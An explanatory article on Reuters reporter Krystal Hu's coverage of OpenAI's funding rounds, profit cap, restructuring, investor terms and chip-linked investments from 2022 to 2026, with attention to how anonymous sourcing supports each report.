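# Krystal Hu's Reuters reporting on OpenAI's fundraising, revenue and finances

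## The reporter and OpenAI's first revenue forecasts, 2022 and 2023

Krystal Hu covers venture capital and startups for the news agency Reuters. Since December 2022 Hu has reported, mostly with colleagues, on who invests in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on what terms they invest, and on how much the company earns and loses. Private companies in the United States generally do not publish accounts, so for years much of what outsiders knew about OpenAI's finances came from reporting by Reuters and its rivals.

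Hu began her career covering technology and politics in China, for the Wall Street Journal in Beijing and Reuters in Shanghai. At Yahoo Finance she reported on Amazon, and members of Congress cited her investigation of its retail practices, according to HumanX's profile *Krystal Hu*. She then covered technology, telecom and media deals on Reuters' finance team for two and a half years. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Reuters' global industry editor for technology, announced in a memo that she would join the technology team on 6 September to cover technology financing and venture capital. Talking Biz News published the memo, in which Li highlighted her stories on Elon Musk's financing for his purchase of Twitter and on the company that was taking Donald Trump's media business public.

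### How reporters cover private deals

Those two deals are a fair test of how reliable reports about fundraising talks are. Trump's media business planned to reach the stock market by merging with Digital World Acquisition Corp, a SPAC (special purpose acquisition company), which is a shell that lists its own shares and then looks for a business to merge with. In November 2021 Hu reported that Digital World was pitching investors on an extra share sale, crediting Bloomberg with having reported the plan earlier. On 1 December Hu (2021) reported that Trump's company wanted to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation close to $3 billion, citing two people familiar with the matter, one of whom had sat through a presentation to investors. Digital World's shares had been down 6% that day but closed up 7%. Three days later the companies announced agreements to raise about $1 billion, as Hu and Babu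 (2021) reported in *Trump's social media venture says it has raised $1 billion*.

In May 2022 Oguh and Hu, in *Musk seeks to put in less money in new Twitter deal financing*, reported that Musk was talking to investment firms, including Apollo and Ares, so that he could tie up less of his own wealth in the $44 billion purchase of Twitter. Within days Musk disclosed $7.1 billion of commitments from other investors, a figure reported in Bloomberg's *Apollo plans to lead US$1B financing for Musk's Twitter bid* (2022). By October Apollo had left the talks, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Apollo, Sixth Street no longer in talks to finance Twitter deal* (2022). The May report was accurate about the talks, but they did not lead to an investment by Apollo.

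Reporters on such deals depend on people who have seen an investor presentation, advise one of the parties, or considered investing and declined. These sources usually insist on anonymity because the terms are confidential, and many of them stand to gain from publication. Publicity about a high valuation helps both a company that is raising money and its existing shareholders. Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* (2008) warned staff that every source has a motive, giving the example of a banker whose bonus may depend on how good a deal he negotiates. It asked for two or three sources when none would go on the record. A story from one anonymous source needed a supervisor's approval, and Reuters' current *Standards & Values* still has a special authorisation procedure for such stories. The handbook also required reporters to describe an unnamed source as precisely as the source would allow, so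 the wording is worth reading closely. "A person briefed on the matter", for example, may know only what someone else passed on.

An exclusive is a news story whose main facts the outlet says it is the first to publish. Reuters usually marks exclusives in the headline, and may also say in the text that it was the first to report the news. When a rival has the news first, Reuters requires its writers to name that rival, including in follow-up stories. Stories that only relay a rival's report, which journalists call pickups, add no evidence because both outlets are relying on the same sources. A story that credits a rival does add evidence if the reporter confirms the news with their own sources. Most of Hu's OpenAI stories name two or three reporters, and readers cannot tell from a shared byline who found which fact.

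### OpenAI's structure and the profit cap

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as TechCrunch recalled when this changed in March 2019. By then OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees something like shares.

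OpenAI (2019) called the new arrangement "capped profit". First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. TechCrunch reported that some people thought such a high cap limited profit in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 would have served many of the same goals.

The 100-times cap applied only to that first round, though later coverage is often unclear about this. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples as the company made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the initial round and made its first deal with OpenAI in July 2019. By 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

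The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their investment.

Stories about OpenAI often use a few finance terms. A pre-money valuation is the value investors put on a company before they add their money, and a post-money valuation includes that money. If investors put $10 billion into a company at a pre-money valuation of $20 billion, the post-money valuation is $30 billion and they own a third of the company. In a secondary share sale, employees or early investors sell shares they already own, so the company receives nothing, but the sale sets a price for the shares. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied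 by twelve. A company that takes in $100 million in December can report annualized revenue of $1.2 billion even if it took in half that over the whole year.

### The forecasts of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About two weeks later, on 15 December, Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022) published the first figures for the company's revenue forecasts in *Exclusive-ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*. Three sources with knowledge of its recent pitch to investors said OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024. These forecasts proved far too low, and they did not cover profit. OpenAI declined to comment on its finances.

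Three sources are good evidence of what OpenAI told investors, but not that the forecast was sound, because a company writes its pitch to attract money. The reporters partly addressed this by also finding people who had heard about the fundraising and did not invest. Some large venture firms that had passed on OpenAI that year doubted that it could justify a higher valuation or compete with rivals such as Google. People who turn down an investment have their own reasons to make the refusal look sensible, but their interest is at least opposed to the company's.

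A single source said a recent secondary sale had valued OpenAI at $20 billion. That is 100 times the revenue OpenAI forecast for 2023 and 20 times its forecast for 2024, which makes the doubts about the price understandable.

Dastin and colleagues also described the profit cap as an unusual restriction for venture investors. How much it restricted them depended on the multiple. Ignoring later share issues, an investor who came in at a $20 billion valuation with a cap of 100 times the investment would reach the limit when OpenAI was worth $2 trillion. With a cap of eight times, the limit would arrive at $160 billion. A single-digit cap would therefore be much more restrictive than the widely quoted cap of 100 for a fund that needed a few enormous successes to pay for its failures.

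The reporters wrote that OpenAI charged developers about a penny, or a little more, for 20,000 words of generated text, and about two cents for an image. The used-car dealer CarMax had used OpenAI's technology, through Microsoft's cloud, to produce thousands of summaries of customer reviews. Jasper, a startup that sold marketing copy written with OpenAI's models, expected revenue of about $80 million for 2022, according to one source. That was about two-fifths of the $200 million OpenAI expected for 2023.

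ChatGPT had passed a million users, but OpenAI still had to work out how to pay for it. Altman had called the operating costs "eye-watering". Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher who ran the startup Hume AI, told the reporters he did not think OpenAI had meant to make a business out of the chatbot. He saw it as a demonstration and a free way to gather feedback. The exclusive gave revenue forecasts but no estimate of OpenAI's costs or losses.

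### Microsoft's larger investment

In the same story, two other sources told Reuters that Microsoft had looked at adding to its stake during 2022. The reporters credited the Wall Street Journal with reporting this earlier. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in October that Microsoft wanted to invest more, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft sets its sights on ChatGPT, Semafor reports*.

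Semafor was the first to report the size of the deal. On 9 January 2023, Liz Hoffman and Reed Albergotti wrote there that Microsoft was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, in a funding round that would value the company at $29 billion. Reuters repeated this, crediting Semafor, in *Microsoft in talks to invest $10 billion in ChatGPT-owner OpenAI* (2023). On 10 January, Bloomberg's *Microsoft escalates talks with the chatbot threatening Google's dominance* (Bass, 2023) and Fortune's *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) reported the figure from their own sources. This made Semafor's figure more credible, which the Reuters story had not done.

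The terms Semafor reported were also unusual. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, according to a Semafor passage that the blog Daring Fireball (2023) quoted. It would then hold a 49% stake, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft may invest $10 billion into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*.

The companies confirmed the investment on 23 January, but not the sum. OpenAI (2023) described it as "multi-year, multi-billion dollar" and added that OpenAI remained a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's governance. Microsoft (2023) called it the third phase of a partnership, after investments in 2019 and 2021. Dastin and colleagues had mentioned only $1 billion of Microsoft funding in December, but Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023) put the 2021 investment at another $2 billion.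 Adding the $10 billion brings the total to $13 billion, the figure given ten months later in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*.

That spring Reuters published another story based on a different outlet's reporting, this time TechCrunch's and without Hu's byline. Babu reported in *OpenAI closes $10 billion funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation* that the round totaled more than $10.3 billion, which probably includes Microsoft's money and a much smaller amount from venture funds.

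### Investors and the board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI's investors had no vote on the decision and did not expect it. The next day Tong, Hu and Dastin, citing one person briefed on the matter, reported that he was discussing a return to OpenAI while also considering a new AI company. The Wall Street Journal, citing its own sources, reported much the same and added that Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital were helping to organise the effort to reinstate him.

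Thrive was leading a purchase of employees' shares that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's firing had put this secondary sale in doubt, and Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023).

On Monday 20 November, Tong, Hu and Godoy reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* that some investors were working with legal advisers to study their options. The investors feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars if OpenAI collapsed, and by then most of its more than 700 employees were threatening to resign. The reporters said it was not clear whether anyone would sue. Mathews (2023) reported the same for Fortune that day, in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, and tied the threat to whether Altman came back.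 A report that investors might sue helps them press a board to reverse itself, whether or not they intend to sue, so both stories are better evidence of pressure on the board than of a coming lawsuit.

The law professors whom Tong and colleagues consulted doubted that the investors could win in court. Venture funds normally get board seats or votes with their shares, but OpenAI's backers had neither. The directors owed their legal duties, such as taking care and avoiding self-dealing, to the nonprofit, and those duties left them wide discretion over who should run it. The operating business was also a limited liability company, which could further shield the directors. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska said that investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to bring one. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut thought employees had more leverage than the funds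 did. The 2019 agreements also suggest that the investors' case was weak, since they had accepted in writing that they could lose their stakes because of the mission.

The reporters' sources put Microsoft's share of the for-profit operating company at 49%. The reporters cited Semafor for the rest of the split, with 49% held by other investors and employees and 2% by the nonprofit. This does not quite match the terms from January, under which Microsoft would reach 49% only after recovering its money. Either the final contract differed from those terms, or the November figure described a staged claim on profits as a simple shareholding. Microsoft's stake gave it no control, and the nonprofit, which held 2%, could dismiss the chief executive.

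OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November (Mollman, 2023). Hu shared one more byline that week. *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) described a letter from staff researchers to the board. The $86 billion share sale was soon back on course, according to Nover. The investors still had no prospect of a say in the next decision like Altman's removal. A week after his return, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI did not expect to give Microsoft, Khosla Ventures or Thrive a seat on its new board (*OpenAI unlikely to offer board seat to Microsoft, other investors*, 2023).

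## The October 2024 funding round and its conditions

Investors had no vote when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but ten months later they were in a stronger position because the company needed much more money. On 14 September 2024, Hu and Kenrick Cai, a Reuters colleague in San Francisco, reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges upending corporate structure, sources say* that OpenAI planned to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, which depended on the company changing its corporate structure and removing the profit cap. They cited sources with direct knowledge of the matter and wrote that no one had reported these conditions before. OpenAI declined to comment.

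### How the convertible notes worked

Investors were to provide the money through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares on terms agreed in advance. Young companies often use them when they and their investors cannot yet settle on a price. OpenAI and its investors did have a price, but an ordinary stake in 2024 would still have come with the profit cap and nonprofit control. With the notes, investors would provide the money first and receive shares once OpenAI had removed both.

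The sources told Hu and Cai that if the restructuring failed, OpenAI would have to renegotiate the valuation at which the notes converted, probably to a lower figure. A lower valuation gives an investor more of the company for the same money. The final $6.6 billion, at a post-money valuation of $157 billion, buys about 4.2% of the company, which agrees with the "more than 4 percent" in Heise's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*. At a hypothetical renegotiated valuation of $100 billion, the same notes would buy 6.6%. The extra 2.4 percentage points would come out of everyone else's stakes, including those of the nonprofit and the employees.

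On 2 October, Hu reported in *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* that investors had also secured a two-year deadline for the changes, and could claw back their capital or renegotiate the valuation if OpenAI missed it. Her sources in September had mentioned only a renegotiation. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) also described the right to ask for the money back that day, citing its own reporting, so more than one newsroom reported this term independently.

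OpenAI might not have been able to pay refunds, because it was losing billions of dollars a year and was raising the money in order to spend it. If it had missed the October 2026 deadline, it would have had to find new investors to repay the old ones, just after failing to restructure as the old ones had asked. A lower conversion price was therefore the more realistic penalty, and the threat of a refund would have helped investors negotiate one. Investors used neither remedy, because OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, about a year early.

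The form of the investment also affected OpenAI's accounts. Before the restructuring, investors held convertible interest rights instead of conventional equity, and US accounting rules treated those rights as liabilities, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). As the company became more valuable, the liability grew, and OpenAI recorded the increase as a loss although no cash left the company. Quartz (2026) reported a large charge of this kind in OpenAI's audited 2025 figures.

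### The plan to end nonprofit control

Eleven days after their story about the notes, Hu and Cai (2024) reported in *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* that OpenAI intended to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation, a company that can legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI already had this form. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake but would no longer control the business. Altman would receive equity, though the sources did not know how much. He had previously taken none, citing the board's limit on directors with a stake.

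Reuters first reported these details. Lawyers and shareholders were still working on the plan, and the nonprofit's nine directors had to approve any change. The following month, a source told the Associated Press that OpenAI was considering a public benefit corporation, according to *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024). Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's board chair, told Beaty that directors had discussed equity for Altman but no specific figures, and had made no decision. His statement supports the substance of the Reuters report, but Reuters' headline was more definite than anything the board would confirm.

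The September story also discussed AI safety. Hu and Cai explained that OpenAI's founders had given the nonprofit full control to protect the mission of creating "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Earlier in 2024 OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI. The reporters wrote that removing nonprofit control could make people in AI safety doubt whether the company still had enough governance to hold itself accountable. They did not quote or name anyone who held this view, so it is their own judgment about how people would react.

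OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company remained focused on building AI that benefits everyone, and that the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist". This did not address the concern that the nonprofit would lose control of the company. The sources had already said that it would survive with a minority stake.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure on the day the story appeared. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had led safety work, had left in May, and Greg Brockman, the president, was on leave. Friedland (2024) noted in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that none of the three had given specific reasons. The Wall Street Journal, however, had described tension between researchers who wanted careful testing and managers who wanted growth. Friedland added that investors did not seem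 too concerned.

Beaty spoke to some critics. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, said that in a joint venture between a charity and a business, the charitable purpose must always win when the two sides conflict. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just shared the Nobel Prize in physics, said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

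The legal argument became more specific in 2025. A contract required the existing operating company to put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a benefit corporation would have no such duty, according to Not For Private Gain, a group that petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They would have to balance the mission against investors' interests, and legal scholars could not find a single case in which a court had enforced a Delaware benefit corporation's public purpose, the newsletter Obsolete reported. Both were responding to a later plan that left the nonprofit formally in charge. The objection is stronger against the September 2024 plan, which would also have removed the nonprofit's control.

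US tax law requires charitable assets to stay in the charitable sector. Some experts told Beaty that OpenAI might therefore have to pay its nonprofit fair market value for whatever the nonprofit gave up, possibly including control. Taylor said the nonprofit would receive full value for its current stake. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports of a stake worth around $37.5 billion, a quarter of $150 billion, and described experts' fears that the conversion might not compensate the charity adequately.

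### The investors' case for a conventional company

In December 2024 OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In other words, a fund investing hundreds of millions of dollars wants shares whose value can rise without limit, in a company whose directors must consider the fund's interests. Fortune (2024) reported that the cap and the structure may already have led some potential investors to decline. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors in the company's recent rounds had declined because of its governance.

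Obsolete, which obtained the lawyers' letter, first wrote that the letter contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October round was oversubscribed, but its author later agreed with a reader that "contradicted" was too strong. Hu and Cai had also reported strong demand on 14 September. The letter and the reports of strong demand can both be true, because investors in the round were buying into the company OpenAI had promised to become. The round shows that investors were willing to supply $6.6 billion before OpenAI restructured, provided they had protection if the restructuring failed, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI could have raised under its old structure.

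Those protections made it financially risky for the nonprofit's board to refuse. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Beaty that regulators often defer to a board's judgment as long as no director stands to gain. Even directors who met that test would probably lose the round's terms, and possibly the money, if they decided that keeping control served the mission better.

Another reply to the critics is that nonprofit control was already weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* argued that governance structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety. AI startups depend on scarce staff and on the resources of large technology companies, which gives both groups power that a corporate charter does not remove. The events of November 2023 fit this argument, since the board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman but he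 was back within five days. Still, legal control gave the nonprofit a claim that regulators could protect. Not For Private Gain later noted that, in the structure OpenAI eventually adopted, the nonprofit kept approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt a model's release.

### Thrive's option

Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's firm, led the round. On 27 September, *OpenAI sees $11.6 billion revenue next year, offers Thrive chance to invest* (Hu and Cai, 2024) reported that Thrive could invest another $1 billion in 2025 at the same valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal. No other investor had this option. Reuters could not find out what the goal was, and both companies declined to comment. The New York Times had published the option and OpenAI's financial figures earlier that day. Hu and Cai credited the Times but also cited people familiar with the matter, so their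 story adds some confirmation.

Thrive was contributing $1.2 billion, partly from its own fund and partly from a special purpose vehicle, which pools money from smaller investors for a single deal. Its previous investment, in 2023, was nearly $130 million, according to Fortune. Thrive had supported Altman's return that November, and Kushner told a Fortune conference that one of his two main reasons for investing was his belief in the person running the company. This history may explain why OpenAI gave Thrive better terms than investors such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

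The option would be valuable if OpenAI's price rose, and the next round, in spring 2025, valued the company at $260 billion before the new money. Shares that cost $1 billion at the October 2024 price would then have been worth about $1.66 billion (260 divided by 157), assuming OpenAI had issued no other shares in between. Thrive would have had a paper gain of about $660 million on the day it invested, at the expense of the other shareholders.

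Thrive does not appear to have used the option in that round. Sri Muppidi originally wrote in her column in The Information that it had, but the column later carried a correction. A person close to the fundraising said Thrive had the option but invested on the same terms as everyone else.

Thrive did get a preferential deal later. In December 2025 it invested about $1 billion at a valuation of $285 billion, according to CNBC's *Thrive Capital invested about $1 billion in OpenAI* (2026). Yuliya Chernova of the Wall Street Journal reported that the transaction was "akin to a call option", a right to buy at a price set in advance, and that OpenAI was separately raising money at $830 billion. The amount and timing match the 2024 option, which ran to the end of 2025 according to a Financial Times profile that appears as Today in the Markets' *Thrive Capital*, but the valuation does not. At the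 October 2024 share price, OpenAI would have been worth $285 billion only if it had about 80% more shares by December 2025. Thrive and OpenAI may have revised the old option or agreed a new one, so the deal is not clear evidence that Thrive bought at the 2024 price.

### The close and Apple's absence

OpenAI announced the completed round on 2 October 2024. The Taipei Times reported that Thrive invested $1.3 billion, Microsoft about $750 million, SoftBank $500 million, Tiger Global $350 million and Altimeter at least $250 million. Nvidia, Khosla Ventures, Fidelity and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX also took part.

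Altimeter's chief executive, Brad Gerstner, defended the price at a conference that day. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), he cited reports that OpenAI expected more than $10 billion of revenue in 2025 and said that ten times projected revenue was not exorbitant for a company about to go public. He had just invested, so he had reason to defend the price. His multiple was also too low, since Fortune used the forecast of $11.6 billion to calculate that investors were paying about 13 times projected revenue.

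Hu's account of the round's close does not mention Apple. She and Cai had written on 14 September that Apple planned to invest, and on 27 September they still listed it among the round's investors. Later that evening, Reuters' *Apple drops out of talks to join OpenAI investment round, WSJ says* (2024) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that Apple had recently left the talks. If the Journal was right about the timing, Apple had probably left before Hu and Cai's second story appeared. When the round closed, a source confirmed to Axios that Apple was not part of it.

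Apple's reason for withdrawing is not publicly known, as PhoneArena's *Apple no longer courting OpenAI like before* noted at the time. John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, suspected that turmoil among OpenAI's leaders and the New York Times' report on its finances had played a part. The two companies had also discussed giving Apple an observer seat on OpenAI's board as part of their agreement to put ChatGPT on Apple devices, but that plan had lapsed, according to the Taipei Times. Apple kept the ChatGPT partnership despite withdrawing from the round.

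### The request about rivals

On the day the round closed, Tong, Cai and Hu reported in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* that OpenAI had asked investors not to fund five companies. Three competed directly with OpenAI in building large language models: Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever had founded after leaving OpenAI. The other two were Perplexity, an AI search company, and Glean, which sells search tools to businesses. The reporters took the inclusion of these two as a sign that OpenAI planned to sell more of its own tools to companies and consumers.

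The request was not legally binding and did not cover investors' existing investments. Venture funds generally avoid direct competitors of companies they own, but Tong and colleagues thought it unusual to give them a list of companies to avoid. Large late-stage investors often back competing companies, and Fidelity already held stakes in both OpenAI and xAI.

The reporters credited the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal with first naming some of the companies. The Financial Times, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, cited three people who said OpenAI had made clear that it expected an exclusive arrangement. Two sources told Kate Clark of The Information about the request. One said there was no contractual obligation to comply and no punishment for ignoring it. An investor who had invested a large sum told her that OpenAI's objection alone would not prevent an investment in a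 rival.

Musk and xAI then used the press reports in asking the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to stop OpenAI from making or enforcing agreements not to invest in its competitors. They argued that a "fund no competitors" edict broke antitrust law, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She called the articles from Reuters and the two newspapers "classic hearsay", Courthouse News reported, and noted that xAI could not produce a declaration from any investor. Altman had submitted a declaration denying the accusation.

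The hearsay rule limits what a court may rely on, since a judge cannot question an anonymous source. The ruling did not find that the reports were wrong. Musk also alleged more than Reuters had reported, because Tong and colleagues had described a request that investors were free to ignore. Altman later denied telling investors that backing a rival would shut them out of future rounds. He acknowledged saying that those who made "non-passive investments" in rivals would stop receiving OpenAI's confidential information, according to a TechCrunch article carried by PoweredByAI, *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*. Losing that information disadvantages an investor, even without a contract.

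An exhibit from Musk's lawsuit shows that Altman had considered something similar. Discussing a board member who had co-founded another AI company, Inflection, he wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. TechCrunch later counted at least a dozen OpenAI investors that had also backed Anthropic, so if investors made such promises in 2024, many did not treat them as lasting.

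## SoftBank, the 2026 round and the plan to list shares

In January 2025, less than four months after OpenAI closed its October 2024 round, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank was in talks to lead a new round of up to $40 billion, according to the sources in Reuters' *SoftBank in talks to lead OpenAI funding round at $300 billion valuation*. They said SoftBank valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. That was about 73% above its pre-money valuation of $150 billion a few months earlier.

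OpenAI announced the round on 31 March. SoftBank agreed to pay $10 billion in mid-April and another $30 billion in December, and planned to bring in other investors for $10 billion of the total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*. SoftBank's total would fall from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company by the end of 2025.

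### A shorter deadline

The October 2024 investors had given OpenAI two years to restructure. In March 2025, about 18 months remained, but SoftBank's terms allowed only nine. SoftBank also had more leverage than the earlier investors because they had already paid, while it could withhold the December payment.

Hu's name is not on Reuters' stories about the round from that March. Pardesi (2025), in *OpenAI close to finalizing $40 billion SoftBank-led funding, Bloomberg News reports*, relayed Bloomberg's report without adding a new source. Two days later, on the Friday before the announcement, Jaspreet Singh reported the new deadline in *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion*. Singh credited the Wall Street Journal with the news but also cited a person familiar with the matter. SoftBank confirmed the condition three days after Singh's story. Singh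 and Harshita Mary Varghese shared the byline on the announcement.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told them that SoftBank might be almost the only investor still willing to fund plans on this scale, and that it might not have enough capital. SoftBank borrowed the first $10 billion from Mizuho and other lenders. It paid $7.5 billion more in November and the last $22.5 billion in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI investment with $22.5B cash infusion* (2025). Luria was right that SoftBank did not have the cash on hand. To help pay for the round, it sold $5.8 billion of Nvidia shares and $4.8 billion of T-Mobile shares, and borrowed $11.5 billion against its stake in the chip designer Arm, for a total of $22.1 billion, almost as much as the final payment.

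### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI restructured in the last week of October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Reuters reported that week, in *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation*, that the foundation kept control of the company and held 26% of it. The foundation also received a warrant that gives it more shares if the company reaches certain milestones. Microsoft owned about 27%.

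This matched the plan Hu and Cai reported in September 2024, except that the nonprofit was then expected to give up control. The plan was not yet final when they reported it, so the difference does not show that their sources misdescribed it. By September 2025, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, had publicly said that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and receive at least $100 billion of equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025).

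Reports in 2024 had discussed a stake of about a quarter for the nonprofit. It received 26% of a company that had become much more valuable, and at a valuation of $500 billion that stake was worth $130 billion. The nonprofit also kept control, which depends on governance rights because 26% of the shares cannot outvote the rest. The stake gives the nonprofit a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, which could conflict with its duty to hold the company back when safety requires it.

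The $500 billion valuation came from a $6.6 billion secondary share sale in the autumn of 2025. The buyers acquired only about 1.3% of OpenAI, so the sale is weaker evidence of the company's value than a round in which investors buy 10% of it. At that price, SoftBank's stake, which SiliconANGLE put at about 11%, was worth roughly $55 billion.

### The plan for a $1 trillion listing

The restructuring also made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. On 30 October 2025, Echo Wang, Kenrick Cai, Deepa Seetharaman and Hu reported in the same Reuters exclusive that OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO) that could value it at up to $1 trillion. They cited three people familiar with the matter, some of whom said OpenAI might file with securities regulators as soon as the second half of 2026. In early discussions, the company had considered raising at least $60 billion.

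The reporters credited the Wall Street Journal with first reporting that OpenAI might list as early as 2027. They added the size of the offering, the valuation and the possible filing date. Their sources warned that all of these could change with the company's growth and market conditions.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that an IPO was "not our focus, so we could not possibly have set a date". Wang and colleagues had not reported that a date was set, so the statement did not contradict their main claims. Two days earlier, Altman had called a listing "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". People familiar with the company's thinking also cited capital needs to the reporters. Altman planned to spend trillions of dollars on computing infrastructure, and a listed company can raise money more efficiently and pay for large acquisitions with its own shares.

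The sources disagreed about when OpenAI would list. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told associates that the company was aiming for 2027, while some advisers expected around late 2026. Friar's date has held up better. Banks and law firms earn fees when a company lists, which is a reason to give less weight to an adviser's early date.

### Nvidia's investment and the circular flow of money

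OpenAI first went back to private investors. According to Pattanaik (2026), in *SoftBank in discussions for up to $30bn additional investment in OpenAI*, Reuters reported in January 2026 that SoftBank was discussing investing up to $30 billion more in OpenAI. The money would be part of a round of up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $830 billion.

Nvidia, whose chips train and run OpenAI's models, had signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that the plan had stalled. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told journalists in Taiwan that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Fortune. He called reports that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense" and promised an investment that would probably be Nvidia's largest ever.

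Later that February Hu, whom Prowly's *Media Database* lists as Reuters' venture capital and technology investment reporter, reported with Méndez that Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion in OpenAI. Their article, *Nvidia close to investing US$30 billion in OpenAI's mega funding round*, relied on one person familiar with the matter, who was not authorised to speak publicly. It credited the Financial Times with reporting that the investment would replace the $100 billion plan. Under that plan, Nvidia was to pay a first $10 billion once OpenAI signed a definitive agreement to buy Nvidia systems, but the source said the agreement had taken much longer than either side expected.

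The same person said OpenAI would spend much of the new capital on Nvidia's chips. The money would then move in a circle:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $30 billion and receives shares.
2. OpenAI uses the cash to buy chips from Nvidia.
3. Nvidia records the purchases as revenue, and still owns the shares.

The effect is close to Nvidia trading chips for a stake in OpenAI. Chips sell for far more than they cost to make, so the stake would cost Nvidia much less than $30 billion.

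Fortune described fears that such "circular spending" hides the real return on the capital. A supplier's sales are normally evidence that customers have money and want the product, but they are weaker evidence of demand if the supplier gave the customer the money. The arrangement also concentrates Nvidia's risk, because if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both a major customer and the value of its OpenAI shares.

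Huang defended the investment, calling OpenAI "one of the most consequential companies of our time". The structure of the round partly supports him, because the source was talking about capital from the whole round, most of which came from investors other than Nvidia. If OpenAI spent half of $110 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would receive $55 billion, of which at most $30 billion could be its own money. The earlier plan, with up to $100 billion from Nvidia and a first payment tied to a purchase agreement, would have been far more circular.

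The other large backers also had business reasons to invest. TechSpot named Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank among the investors, and noted that a renegotiated agreement with Microsoft gave OpenAI more freedom to work with other cloud providers, including Amazon. Amazon can now earn back part of its investment by selling computing power to OpenAI. SoftBank is OpenAI's partner in Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centers. Because all three had such interests, the price they accepted is less informative about OpenAI's value than one set by investors who wanted only a financial return. The spending is sound only if OpenAI's own customers pay enough to cover the cost of the chips.

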